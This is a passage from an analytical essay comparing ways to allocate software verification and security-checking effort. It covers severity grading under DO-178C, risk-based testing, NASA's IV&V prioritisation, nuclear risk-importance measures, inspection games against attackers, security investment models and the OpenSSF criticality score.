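Another argument for a fixed list is that an outsider can audit it. The FAA's circular tells developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and to make the evidence available on request. LDRA describes four reviews at different stages of a project, in which regulators' representatives examine that evidence. An auditor can confirm that the tests reached 100% decision coverage, but has no comparable way to confirm that a module has a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

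Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, doubted that software standards in general were so easy to audit. They looked at more than 250 and argued that many requirements were too imprecise to judge compliance objectively. This criticism doesn't apply to coverage percentages, but they make up only a few of DO-178C's objectives.

A fixed rule may also be harder to weaken under commercial pressure. When a project is late, a manager can argue that a module is less likely to fail than the engineers thought, and the engineers will struggle to prove otherwise. The manager would find it harder to argue that a crash would kill fewer people. Under the FAA's circular, the rule also holds for software with an acceptable service history. A manufacturer that wants to reuse such software in a more critical function than its existing level allows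 must bring the evidence up to the higher level.

However, pressure to reduce verification work may shift to the grading of severity. By Eurocontrol's figures, moving a component from level A to level C would cut the work per line by 70–80%, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to argue for a milder failure category.

### Whether severity puts effort where it does the most good

The severity of a failure does not show where another hour of checking would find a fault. In the three-component example, allocating hours according to impact leaves more than twice the expected loss of the best plan, even when every estimate is correct. Every component at a given criticality level must also meet the same objectives, so a short routine that has worked for years and a complicated new one both need MC/DC if they are level A.

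The objection also applies to the kind of checking. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2013 observation by the computer scientist John Rushby that every commercial avionics software incident reported by then had arisen because the requirements for individual components were wrong. The components worked as specified, but together they did not do what the larger system needed. MC/DC cannot find such mistakes, because it measures how well tests exercise the code that programmers wrote from those requirements. An hour spent on the requirements might therefore do more good than an hour spent on the extra coverage that level A requires over level B.

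Heimdahl and colleagues tested one way of using that hour by applying STPA, a hazard-analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system, to aircraft flight-guidance software. STPA found three times as many safety problems in the requirements as a fault-tree analysis did. This is a single comparison, and Leveson invented STPA. Rushby's observation is also limited because it covers software that had already passed the required checks. Coding faults may be missing from the incident record because those checks removed them.

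Fenton and Neil found no evidence that any existing software standard met their criteria for effectiveness, which required it to improve the software at a reasonable cost. They were more troubled that the standards' wording made it impossible to determine whether any of them did. They also thought that the standards concentrated on how developers work and included too little about the finished product, although a good process does not guarantee a good product.

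Defenders of DO-178C rely mainly on its record. The FAA paid for the study by Heimdahl and colleagues to find cheaper alternatives that would be no less safe. The researchers reviewed standards used in other industries, including space and medicine, and found nothing better. They described avionics software as "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive" and saw no evidence that the industry needed to change its approach radically. Most of the practitioners they polled thought their own company's standard was effective, but they were judging a system they worked in. A good overall record also does not show how much the levels contributed to it.

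Defenders also answer the complaint about wasted effort by looking for cheaper ways to meet the same objectives. Heimdahl and colleagues report that Airbus and Dassault-Aviation replaced some testing of small units of code with formal verification and saved money, especially in maintenance. After a change, engineers could rerun the verification instead of rewriting and repeating many tests. Asked which method they would most recommend, practitioners most often chose getting the requirements right, which a team can do at any level.

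The assigned level is also only a minimum, so a team can spend more time wherever it expects to find faults. But the mandatory work at level A may use up most of the budget. Levels C and D require less work, so the team has more freedom to assign any remaining hours based on where it thinks faults are likely.

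## The case for weighing likelihood as well as harm

Severity grading treats two components alike if their worst failures would be equally bad, even when one has run unchanged for ten years and the other is new. Engineers who prefer to use expected loss object that this discards useful information. Past defects, recent changes and the complexity of the code are evidence of where faults are likely, and a planner can use them without knowing any probability exactly.

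Suppose an old component and a new one would each cause a loss of 1,000 if they failed. The old one has a 1% chance of containing a fault and the new one has a 10% chance. Checking a component halves its chance about every seven hours. If a team has 20 hours and considers only severity, it gives each component 10 hours and leaves an expected loss of 40.5. If it spends all 20 hours on the new component, the expected loss is 23.5.

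Much weaker evidence still helps. Suppose the team knows that one component has a 1% chance of a fault and the other 10%, but its evidence correctly identifies the more fault-prone one only 80% of the time. The best plan then gives 15.4 hours to the component that seems more fault-prone and 4.6 to the other, and the expected loss averages 35.3. The best plan becomes an equal split only if the evidence is no better than a coin toss. This calculation leaves out the effort of gathering the evidence and the risk that someone under pressure will slant it.

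### Risk-based testing

Software teams put the idea into practice through risk-based testing, in which estimates of risk guide the work from planning to the final report. Felderer and Schieferdecker (2019), in *A taxonomy of risk-based testing*, describe it as widely used in industry. A typical team works in five steps:

1. List the items at risk. An item may be a component, a requirement, a source file or a general danger such as a security breach.
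2. Score each item's likelihood of failure and its impact. Signs of a high likelihood include complex code, new technology, frequent changes, earlier defects and inexperienced developers. Experts can judge the scores, or a formula can produce them from measurements.
3. Combine the two scores, usually by multiplying them, and sort the items.
4. Choose how deeply to test each item. A high-risk component might get an independent review and tests with abnormal inputs, while a low-risk one gets a few tests of normal use. The team also decides when to stop, for example when the remaining risk falls below a set limit.
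5. Rescore the items as results arrive. A module that fails many of its early tests moves up the list.

The method does not need the signs in step 2 to predict faults well, only better than chance.

Step 3 can go wrong because the scores are usually ranks, not quantities. For example, a payments company might score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, with each point representing a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 means a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure in a year, and an impact of 1 means a loss of $1,000.

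| Component | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product of scores | Actual expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ledger | 1 (0.0001) | 5 ($10 million) | 5 | $1,000 |
| Monthly report | 2 (0.001) | 3 ($100,000) | 6 | $100 |
| Currency conversion | 3 (0.01) | 3 ($100,000) | 9 | $1,000 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the ledger last, although its expected loss is ten times that of the monthly report and equal to that of currency conversion. Multiplication underrates rare, severe failures, the kind that supporters of severity grading worry about most. Adding the scores would give the right order here, because each step on either scale represents a factor of ten. Addition would fail if a step represented a factor of ten on one scale and a factor of two on the other.

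Felderer and Schieferdecker distinguish numerical risk values, which allow calculation, from qualitative ones, which allow only sorting and comparison. Even a correct ranking can hide large differences. If each likelihood score and each harm score covers a tenfold range, two components with the same pair of scores can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. A team with rough numbers for likelihood and harm should therefore multiply those instead of the scores. A team with only ranks can draw up a grid that sets the depth of testing for every pair of scores, which requires the team to decide openly how a rare disaster compares with a frequent nuisance.

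### How NASA chooses what to check independently

NASA has used grids of this kind to direct its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, in which analysts outside the development team examine a project's software. The agency set up the programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission on the *Challenger* accident. NASA requires IV&V on certain high-priority, high-risk projects, but the analysts must still choose which parts of the software to examine most closely.

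NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Criteria* (2000), an early proposal for selecting the projects themselves, sorted the consequences of software failure into four classes. Consequences were "grave" if a failure could kill someone or destroy more than $100 million of equipment, "substantial" if it could cause serious injury or the loss of a whole mission, and "marginal" if it could cause a partial mission failure. When judging the danger to people, raters had to ignore manual overrides and fail-safe devices.

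The proposal estimated likelihood from facts available before a project won approval. These included how many organisations were writing the software, whether the deadline could move, how mature the developer's working methods were and how new the technology was. The deadline and the working methods carried twice the weight of the other two. Raters added the weighted scores and plotted the total, which could range from 16 to 256, against the consequence class. A project in the high-risk area of the chart had to undergo IV&V. One in the intermediate area got a smaller independent assessment, which could recommend full IV&V.

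The proposal conceded that nobody could calculate an exact probability of failure so early in a project. It argued that order-of-magnitude estimates were adequate for deciding whether a project needed IV&V, since that decision has only a few possible outcomes. It also claimed that its indicators had proved to be signs of later software problems, but presented no supporting data.

NASA later applied the same two dimensions within individual projects, through its Software Integrity Level Assessment Process. Analysts scored each software component for consequence, which covered danger to people, danger to equipment and loss of performance. They also scored its error potential, using factors such as the developers' experience and the software's complexity. The two scores determined which tasks from a standard list applied to the component, so one that scored high on both received more kinds of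 analysis than one that scored low.

The current procedure, NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), again has analysts rate impact and likelihood to find the most critical areas of a system, and they repeat the ratings during the project. If a software change introduces a new hazard, the IV&V managers assess how it affects their priorities, then add, drop or rescale tasks. The framework sets objectives and lets each team choose the tasks to meet them.

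*Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance* (Savarino, Fitz and colleagues, 2015) describes how analysts do this in practice. They first divide the system into the behaviours that the software must make the spacecraft perform and the pieces of software involved. They then place each behaviour on a five-by-five grid of impact and likelihood. Software that detects and responds to faults usually ranks high, because the safety of the crew and the spacecraft depends on it.

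On the Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed the Curiosity rover in 2012, analysts rated the rover's daily wake-up sequence as critical. They set out to show that the rover would always wake in a safe configuration, and reviewed the requirements, design, code and test documents for that behaviour. They found only minor issues and concluded that the rover would always wake safely. Savarino and colleagues give the case as a simplified illustration, and it does not show whether the same hours spent on a lower-rated behaviour would have uncovered more issues.

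### Importance measures in nuclear power

American nuclear regulation has a more numerical version of the approach. The rule 10 CFR 50.69, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2004, lets the operator of a power plant sort its equipment again according to how much each item matters to the plant's risk. Under the older classification, equipment is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it in a defined set of accidents. All such equipment has to meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and documentation, even if its failure would barely change the chance of an accident. An operator that adopts the voluntary rule ends up with four groups:

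| Older classification | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Special requirements stay in force | Ordinary industrial practice can replace many special requirements |
| Not safety-related | Operator gives it extra attention | No extra attention |

The savings come mainly from safety-related equipment of low significance, which the operator can buy and maintain more cheaply. The operator must still have reasonable confidence that this equipment will work when needed.

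The operator sorts the equipment using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core. Engineers use the model to calculate two measures for each component. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from combinations including that component. Risk achievement worth is the total risk if the component were certain to fail, divided by the current total risk.

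A tiny cooling system shows how they differ. Cooling fails if a valve fails, if two pumps both fail, or if a heater fails during extreme cold. The valve fails on 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the plant needs cooling, and each pump independently fails on 1 in 50. The heater fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, but extreme cold coincides with only 2 in 10,000. Because the probabilities are small, adding them gives a close approximation to the total:

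0.0001 + (0.02 × 0.02) + (0.001 × 0.0002) = 0.0005002

The two pumps together contribute 0.0004 of the total of 0.0005002, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.80. If one pump were certain to fail, the total would rise to 0.0201, about 40 times its present value.

| Component | Failure probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
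| Each pump | 0.02 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Heater | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 1.4 |

NEI 00-04, the industry's guidance for applying the rule, treats a component as a candidate for high significance if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. The valve and the pumps exceed both thresholds, and the heater exceeds neither.

Fussell-Vesely importance corresponds to expected loss, since it gives the most that perfect checking of one component could reduce risk, as a share of the total. Risk achievement worth is closer to severity, and it protects against a bad estimate of likelihood. Suppose the engineers wrongly believed that the valve failed only once in 10 million occasions. Its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop to 0.00025, well below the threshold, but its risk achievement worth would be about 2,500, so the valve would remain a candidate for high significance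 despite the thousandfold error.

The rule also requires a panel of plant experts to review the sorting based on these numbers. The operator must show that any increase in risk would be small, for example by recalculating the total on the assumption that equipment in the low-significance groups is less reliable. The operator must also review the sorting against new experience at least once every two refuelling outages. These steps are easier for pumps and valves than for software, because the industry has decades of failure records for similar hardware.

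### Testing according to use

Usage records are often easier to get than failure records, and they provide part of the evidence about likelihood. A fault in a function that customers use all day has more chances to cause a failure than the same fault in a function they use once a year. In testing by operational profile, engineers estimate how often customers use each function and select test cases at random in the same proportions.

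Suppose 90% of the requests to the payments company's system are payments, 9.9% are refunds and 0.1% are account closures. If f is the probability that a request of a given kind fails, then

failures per request = 0.9 · f(payments) + 0.099 · f(refunds) + 0.001 · f(closures)

A team with 10,000 tests would run about 9,000 payments, 990 refunds and 10 closures. If the profile is right, the share of these tests that fail directly estimates the failure rate customers will see. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) cautions that the profile is often unknown and liable to change.

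The plain version of the method also doesn't account for impact. For example, one fault might make 1 payment in 10,000 fail, at a cost of $10 each, while another corrupts records in 1 closure in 50, at a cost of $5,000 each. In a million requests, the payment fault would cost $900 and the closure fault $100,000. Yet 9,000 payment tests would have a 59% chance of triggering the payment fault, while 10 closure tests would have only an 18% chance of triggering the closure fault.

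The team can correct this by moving 190 tests from payments to closures. This raises the chance of triggering the closure fault to 98% and lowers the chance of triggering the payment fault only from 59% to 58.6%. To keep the extra closure tests from distorting the estimate of the overall failure rate, the team multiplies each function's observed failure rate by its share of real use, as in the formula above.

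### Plans that change as results arrive

Huang and Lyu's ten-module example showed that a moderate error in one estimate, or in two at once, does not require a completely new plan. When they raised the expected faults in two modules by 40%, the optimal efforts for those two rose by 11% and 15%, and no other module lost more than 6%. A manager who discovers errors of this size during testing can correct the plan by moving about 1,300 of the 50,000 hours.

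Huang and Lyu also solved the reverse problem, in which the team must reduce the remaining faults to 100 with as little effort as possible. In this version, 40% more faults in one module raised its optimal effort by 804 hours, compared with 757 under a fixed budget, because extra hours for one module no longer have to come from the others.

Alasmari and colleagues built a tool, VERACITY, that revises the plan automatically after each round of tests. It is meant to decide, at the lowest testing cost, whether a system meets numerical requirements such as a minimum success rate, rather than to find faults to repair. Suppose a web server must handle at least 92% of requests successfully, and the tests so far show with 99% confidence that the true figure is between 76% and 98%. That range includes 92%, so the team needs more tests, and the tool works out which components to test next.

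Each round follows the same procedure:

1. Use all the results so far to calculate a range for every requirement.
2. Stop if every range lies on the right side of its limit, or if any range lies wholly on the wrong side, because one violation settles the matter.
3. Otherwise, divide the round's budget among the components according to sensitivity, which is how much a small change in a component's reliability would change the undecided results.
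4. Divide each component's share by the cost of testing it once, which gives the number of tests.
5. Run the tests and start the next round.

In step 3, the tool gives more weight to requirements whose limit lies near the middle of the range, because these are the hardest to settle. If one requirement looks likely to fail, the tool considers only that one, since proving the violation would end the work.

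Suppose a system calls service A for every request and service B for one request in ten. If a and b are their failure probabilities, the system's failure probability is roughly a + 0.1b, so it is ten times as sensitive to a as to b. With a round budget of 1,100 units, A's share is 1,000 and B's is 100. If a test of A uses 1 unit and a test of B uses 2, the tool orders 1,000 tests of A and 50 of B.

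Alasmari and colleagues compared this method, VERACITY, with dividing each round's budget equally. Their main example was a system that monitors patients at home and relies on three outside services for medical analysis, medicine deliveries and alarms. VERACITY settled all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000, while equal division needed 125,000.

They then simulated 33 versions of this system and 30 of an online shop. When every test cost the same, VERACITY needed the smaller budget in roughly 70–85% of cases, depending on the system and the confidence level. Equal division was sometimes cheaper, usually by a small margin. The median extra cost of equal division when test costs varied was:

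| Confidence level | Patient monitoring | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% |
| 95% | 42% | 26% |
| 99% | 335% | 38% |

Equal division is easy to beat, and testing by operational profile would have been a more demanding comparison. The simulations also drew the unknown probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated components failed often. A team testing a component that fails once in a million uses would see almost no failures to learn from. VERACITY does not directly account for how many times it has already tested each component, which Alasmari and colleagues plan to change.

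### Rare and severe failures

The strongest objection to using likelihood is that the worst failures usually have the least data. NASA's article *Reducing Risk in Software-Driven Hazards Across NASA Programs* (2026) describes a review that used generative AI to extract every software-related hazard from a database shared by several spaceflight programmes. Many of the hazards could be catastrophic even when engineers had rated them unlikely. If those ratings are too low, a plan based on expected loss will neglect software that could destroy a spacecraft.

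Some of these failures are rare only because the situation that triggers them is rare, as with Sizewell B's protection software. Testers can then simulate the situation thousands of times, measure how often the software fails, and multiply that rate by the number of times they expect the situation to arise. This does not work when the software fails only once in many millions of tries even in the triggering situation.

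Engineers can also estimate the likelihood of a rare event from the likelihoods of more common ones. In the cooling example, both pumps fail together on only 1 in 2,500 occasions, but each pump fails on 1 in 50, which a few hundred tests can measure fairly well. The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, and software often breaks that assumption. If both pumps ran the same control program, and a fault in it stopped both on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the chance of losing cooling would triple from about 0.0005 to 0.0015. NASA's review lists defects shared by redundant units running identical software among its ten most common hazards.

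When neither method works, the planner can still refuse to assume a lower likelihood than the evidence supports. Suppose that, before testing, every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. After n independent tests without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is

1 / (n + 2)

If a component has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the formula puts its likelihood of failure at about 1 in 3,000. If a failure would cause a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is about 333 per use. A second component causes a loss of only 1,000 when it fails but is known to fail in 5% of uses, so its expected loss is 50 per use. The first has the higher expected loss even though nobody has ever seen it fail. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the first component's expected loss would be only 10 per use, less than the second's.

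The formula can't confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours, and its starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic. But it moves a severe component up the queue when data is lacking, which is the opposite of what critics fear. When the evidence is equally thin for every component, the likelihood estimates are equal and the order depends on impact alone, as it does under severity grading. The two rules still give different results for a dangerous component with a long and relevant record of working correctly. The expected-loss rule would move some of that component's verification hours to less proven code, while a standard such as DO-178C would still require the full set of checks.

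## The case for planning against an attacker

An attacker can look for the components that nobody checked and start with those. The likelihood of a compromise therefore depends partly on which components a team checks. Severity grading and the expected-loss rule, however, both treat the danger from each component as something the team can assess before deciding what to check.

The earlier three-component example shows how this changes the best plan. Suppose each probability is now the chance that an attack on the component would succeed, and the attacker picks the component with the highest expected loss. The plan with the lowest total expected loss left 4.8 in A, 2.4 in B and 1.6 in C, so the attacker would pick A. The defender therefore has to minimize the largest of the three figures instead of their sum. With 20 hours, the best plan is to spend 11 on A, 9 on B and none on C, which leaves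 3.3 in each of A and B. C stays at 3.0, so the attacker would not pick it. Against accidents, this plan would be slightly worse than the earlier one, because its three figures add up to 9.6 instead of 8.8.

### What a compromise can reach

A compromised component can do far more damage than the same component failing by accident. The damage depends on the component's privilege, meaning what it has permission to do while it runs, on how many other components depend on it, and on whether it can alter others. It also depends on how hard the tampering is to detect, since an attacker can keep doing damage until someone notices.

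A hypothetical company sells a payroll program, an invoicing program and a document viewer. The first two use the same small library to format dates. A 300-line build tool turns the source code of all three products into the files that customers install, and the build tool uses a compression library.

| Compromised component | What it can alter | Damage per week | Weeks until detection | Impact |
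|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Nothing else | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Invoicing | Nothing else | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Document viewer | Nothing else | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Date library | Payroll and invoicing | 160 | 2 | 320 |
| Build tool | All three products | 170 | 6 | 1,020 |
| Compression library | The build tool, and so all three products | 170 | 6 | 1,020 |

To find the weekly damage, an analyst starts at one component, follows every path to the components it can alter, and adds up the damage from each product reached, counting each product once. Tampering by the build tool takes longer to detect because it appears only in the finished files, not in the source code that reviewers read.

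If the build tool broke, the company would release an update a day late, so a team that graded components by accidental failure would rank it near the bottom. But compromising it would do five times as much harm as compromising payroll, the most valuable product it builds. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered the build process of the American software company SolarWinds so that its own signed updates carried a back door, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The back door that an engineer found in the compression library xz Utils in 2024 likewise targeted a different program that loaded the library.

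### An inspection game

Knowing the impacts is not enough if the attacker can predict the plan. Inspection games model this problem mathematically. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a kind in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that someone is obeying rules they have a reason to break. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

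The simplest version has two components, X and Y, which are worth 100 and 50 to an attacker. The defender can check only one, a check always stops an attack on that component, and an attacker who is stopped gains nothing. If the defender checks X with probability p, and Y otherwise, the attacker's expected gains are

from X: 100 · (1 − p)

from Y: 50 · p

| Defender's plan | Gain from attacking X | Gain from attacking Y | Attacker's best gain |
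|---|---|---|---|
| Always check X | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Check X with probability 2/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The best plan makes the attacker indifferent between the two targets. Setting 100 · (1 − p) equal to 50 · p gives p = 2/3, at which the attacker gains 33.3 from either target. A lower p would let the attacker gain more from X, and a higher p would let the attacker gain more from Y.

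The same reasoning works for any number of components. If component i is worth v to the attacker, and w is the attacker's gain under the best plan, the defender should check that component with probability

c = 1 − w / v

and finds w by requiring the probabilities to add up to the number of checks available. A component worth less than w gets no checks. Adding a third component worth 20 would therefore change nothing in the example. If it were worth 40, the defender would check the three with probabilities of 64%, 27% and 9%, and the attacker's gain would rise to 36.4.

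The defender can publish these probabilities, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret. An attacker who knows that they are 2/3 and 1/3 still cannot expect more than 33.3. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on such games to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights.

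### When randomising fails

If the attacker can see the draw before acting, the random plan is worse than a fixed one. The attacker waits to learn which component the defender checked and attacks the other, gaining 50 two-thirds of the time and 100 one-third of the time, or 66.7 on average. Always checking X would hold the gain to 50. The figures are the same if the attacker can attack both components at once. Korzhyk and colleagues found more generally that when an attacker can hit several targets, a plan designed for one who observes the odds is often no longer a best response to one who does not.

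Randomising also helps less when checks are unreliable. If a check catches only 60% of compromises, the defender does best by checking X 89% of the time, and the attacker can still gain 46.7, only slightly less than the 50 they could gain if the defender always checked X. If a check catches 50% or fewer, the defender should check X every time.

Even under the best plan, an attack on X succeeds one time in three and an attack on Y two times in three. An operator who could not survive a single successful attack has to check both components or change the system. If an attacker can try X five times, with a new random draw before each attempt and no penalty for getting caught, the chance of at least one success is 87%. In the two-component game, a penalty of about 71 for getting caught would make the attack unprofitable on average, but defenders can rarely impose one on an anonymous attacker in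 another country.

These conditions limit the method's use in software. An airport terminal loses its protection when the police patrol moves to another, whereas an audited component stays audited until someone changes it. Open-source projects also often publish their audit reports, so attackers can see which components were chosen. Randomising inspections makes more sense for a stream of new changes or releases, because an attacker must submit a malicious change before knowing whether anyone will inspect it.

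Von Stengel's model covers a stream of this kind. A team has one inspection to use on the next three releases. The attacker plans one malicious change, can see when the team has used its inspection, and loses as much from detection as a success would bring. The team should inspect the first release with probability 1/4. If it did not inspect the first, it should inspect the second with probability 1/3, and if the inspection is still unused, the third for certain. The attacker then gains half the value of a success on average. If detection carried no loss for the attacker, the attacker would gain two-thirds of that value on average, even against the team's best plan.

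Announcing such a plan can even help the inspector. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. In one of von Stengel's versions of the game, the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

For this calculation, the defender must estimate what the attacker wants, which may differ from what the defender fears losing. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that appeal equally to the attacker but matter differently to the defender. Covering each target a third of the time minimises the attacker's best result, but another plan protects the defender better in the worst case. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, note that most models with several inspectors assume a fully known adversary and identical inspection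 resources. They relax both assumptions and ask which resources the inspector should buy. Software teams face a similar choice between reviewers, static analysers and fuzzers.

### Weakest links

Different people often maintain the components of one system, and each decides how much effort to put in. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three ways their efforts can combine, using city walls as an example. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on the wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and safety depends only on the highest one.

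Suppose that, working alone, one maintainer would spend ten hours a week on security and another would spend two. In the total-effort case, the first spends ten hours and the second none. In the weakest-link case, neither spends more than two, because the first maintainer's extra hours would achieve nothing. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the security of the whole system. Varian also shows that adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom the work is costly.

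The weakest-link argument favours spending audit money on components whose maintainers have the least time or reason to check them. However, *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that a secure system is not like a chain, because engineers build spare protection into properly designed systems, as they do with planes and bridges. If an attacker has to get through two layers, work on the stronger layer is not wasted. In the earlier example, the build tool is a weak link because nobody independently checks the files it produces. Building the files again on a separate machine and comparing the two results would add a layer.

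Varian also adds an attacker whose chance of success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than it costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying again. If the attacker has this advantage instead, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying.

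### How much security is worth buying

The expected-loss model divides a fixed budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how large that budget should be. A firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss, and in their examples it reaches that point early.

The exponential curve used in the expected-loss model shows why. Let E be the expected loss before any spending, and let each dollar remove a fraction b of whatever loss remains. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss when b · E · e^(−bz) = 1, so the best amount to spend is

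z = ln(bE) / b

and as a share of the expected loss it is

z / E = ln(bE) / (bE)

The function ln(x) / x has a maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, at x = e. The firm should therefore never spend more than 37% of the expected loss, however effective the spending is.

Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two other families of curves, which give the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm spends z. The formulas are v / (αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where v is the probability before any spending and α and β measure how well the spending works. If the potential loss is $400,000, v = 0.5, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the expected loss before any spending is $200,000, and the best investment under the first formula is about $41,400, or 21% of that expected loss. Under the second formula, with the same potential loss and α, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, or if v is above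 about 0.7, where the information costs too much to protect. The model leaves out catastrophic losses, for which Gordon and Loeb thought it unrealistic to consider only the average outcome.

The 37% limit does not hold for every curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson kept the original assumptions and constructed cases where the best investment is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the share could approach 100%. This happens when nearly every dollar reduces the expected loss by as much as the one before it, until the threat is gone. A firm that expects to lose $100,000 and can steadily reduce that to zero by spending $95,000 should spend nearly all of the $95,000.

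*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that later work proved the limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. But that result treats the threat as fixed. Ebel and Mitra instead let the attacker see how well the defender has protected the system and then decide how many times to attack.

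In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.75 / (1 + z), where z is the defender's spending. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a best investment of 1.7 for this curve. But at that level the attacker makes about 3.6 attempts, compared with 1.9 against an undefended system, and the defender's spending and expected loss add up to 8.6. If the defender spends 6.9, the chance of success per attempt falls to about 0.095 and attacking is no longer profitable. The defender then loses only the 6.9, which is the lowest total available. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence. Their model has only one target, so it does not show what happens when a deterred attacker moves on to another component.

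### How open-source programmes choose what to check

Companies and governments that pay for checks on open-source software need a way to choose among a very large number of projects. The Securing Critical Projects WG's *Criticality Score*, which comes from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates projects from 0 to 1 using ten signals:

score = Σ [ α · log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ] / Σ α

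S is the value of a signal, α is its weight, and T is a threshold above which a higher value adds nothing. The number of contributors and the number of times other projects mention the project in their change records each have a weight of 2. Age, commits per week, comments and the number of contributing organisations each have a weight of 1. Releases and two measures of reported issues each have a weight of 0.5, and time since the last update has a weight of −1.

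Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, scores 0.99. A hypothetical library with 100,000 mentions by other projects would score about 0.39 if it were 15 years old, last changed a year ago, and had two contributors and almost no recent activity. Raising its mentions to 500,000 would lift the score only to 0.42, because the score uses the logarithm of mentions and gives most of its weight to other signals. Naveen (2023), in *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects*, warns that the score mainly measures activity and that some inactive projects with low scores have many dependents. The score also has no signal for privilege or for the ability to alter other software, so it would leave out much of what makes the build tool important.

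The US government's definition of critical software starts from those properties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it under Executive Order 14028 of May 2021. Software qualifies if it, or a component it directly depends on, runs with or manages elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, performs a function critical to trust, or operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. NIST suggested starting with software that organisations run on their own premises and leaving other categories for later phases, including development and packaging tools such as the build tool in the example.

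Funding programmes also rely on some idea of criticality, which *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software (2024)* calls the keyword behind funding decisions. The paper notes that essential software need not be popular, and gives as examples implementations of DNS, which turns website names into network addresses, and BGP, which directs traffic between networks. Some critical projects may have missed out because their maintainers did not know the funds existed. OpenSSF has described its evaluation of what the funding achieved as "largely anecdotal", so there is little evidence that the money went where it did the most good.

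Automated bug-finding lets defenders cover more projects. OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project, which began in 2022, set out to directly help a few of the most critical projects and to scan a much longer list automatically. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams' AI systems searched widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, and also found some real ones. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that the company's own AI tools found vulnerabilities in several cryptographic projects, including Cloudflare's CIRCL library, but missed others that the company found later.

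### Whether attacks are moving to smaller targets

Cheaper bug-finding should make smaller targets worth attacking. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, only targets worth more than about $200,000 are profitable to attack. If the cost falls to $1,000, the threshold falls to about $20,000.

zkSecurity claims that this is already happening and that exploits of smaller projects are "increasing exponentially". It cites counts of cryptocurrency hacks by the security firm PeckShield, which rose from 16 in January 2026 to about 40 a month from April to June and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's, or $2.7 million per hack. By comparison, figures that zkSecurity cites from the data company CoinGecko work out at $14.8 million per incident between January 2025 and July 2026.

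This is weak evidence of a shift towards smaller targets, though it more clearly supports a rise in the number of attacks on cryptocurrency projects. The two firms may count incidents differently, and a single theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 accounts for roughly 40% of CoinGecko's total. A smaller loss can also come from a large project that stopped an attack early. The monthly count was roughly level from April to June, which does not fit steady exponential growth, and the totals don't show how many attackers used AI. zkSecurity also has a commercial interest, since it sells audits. Cryptocurrency projects are unusual targets because a successful attacker can often take the money immediately.

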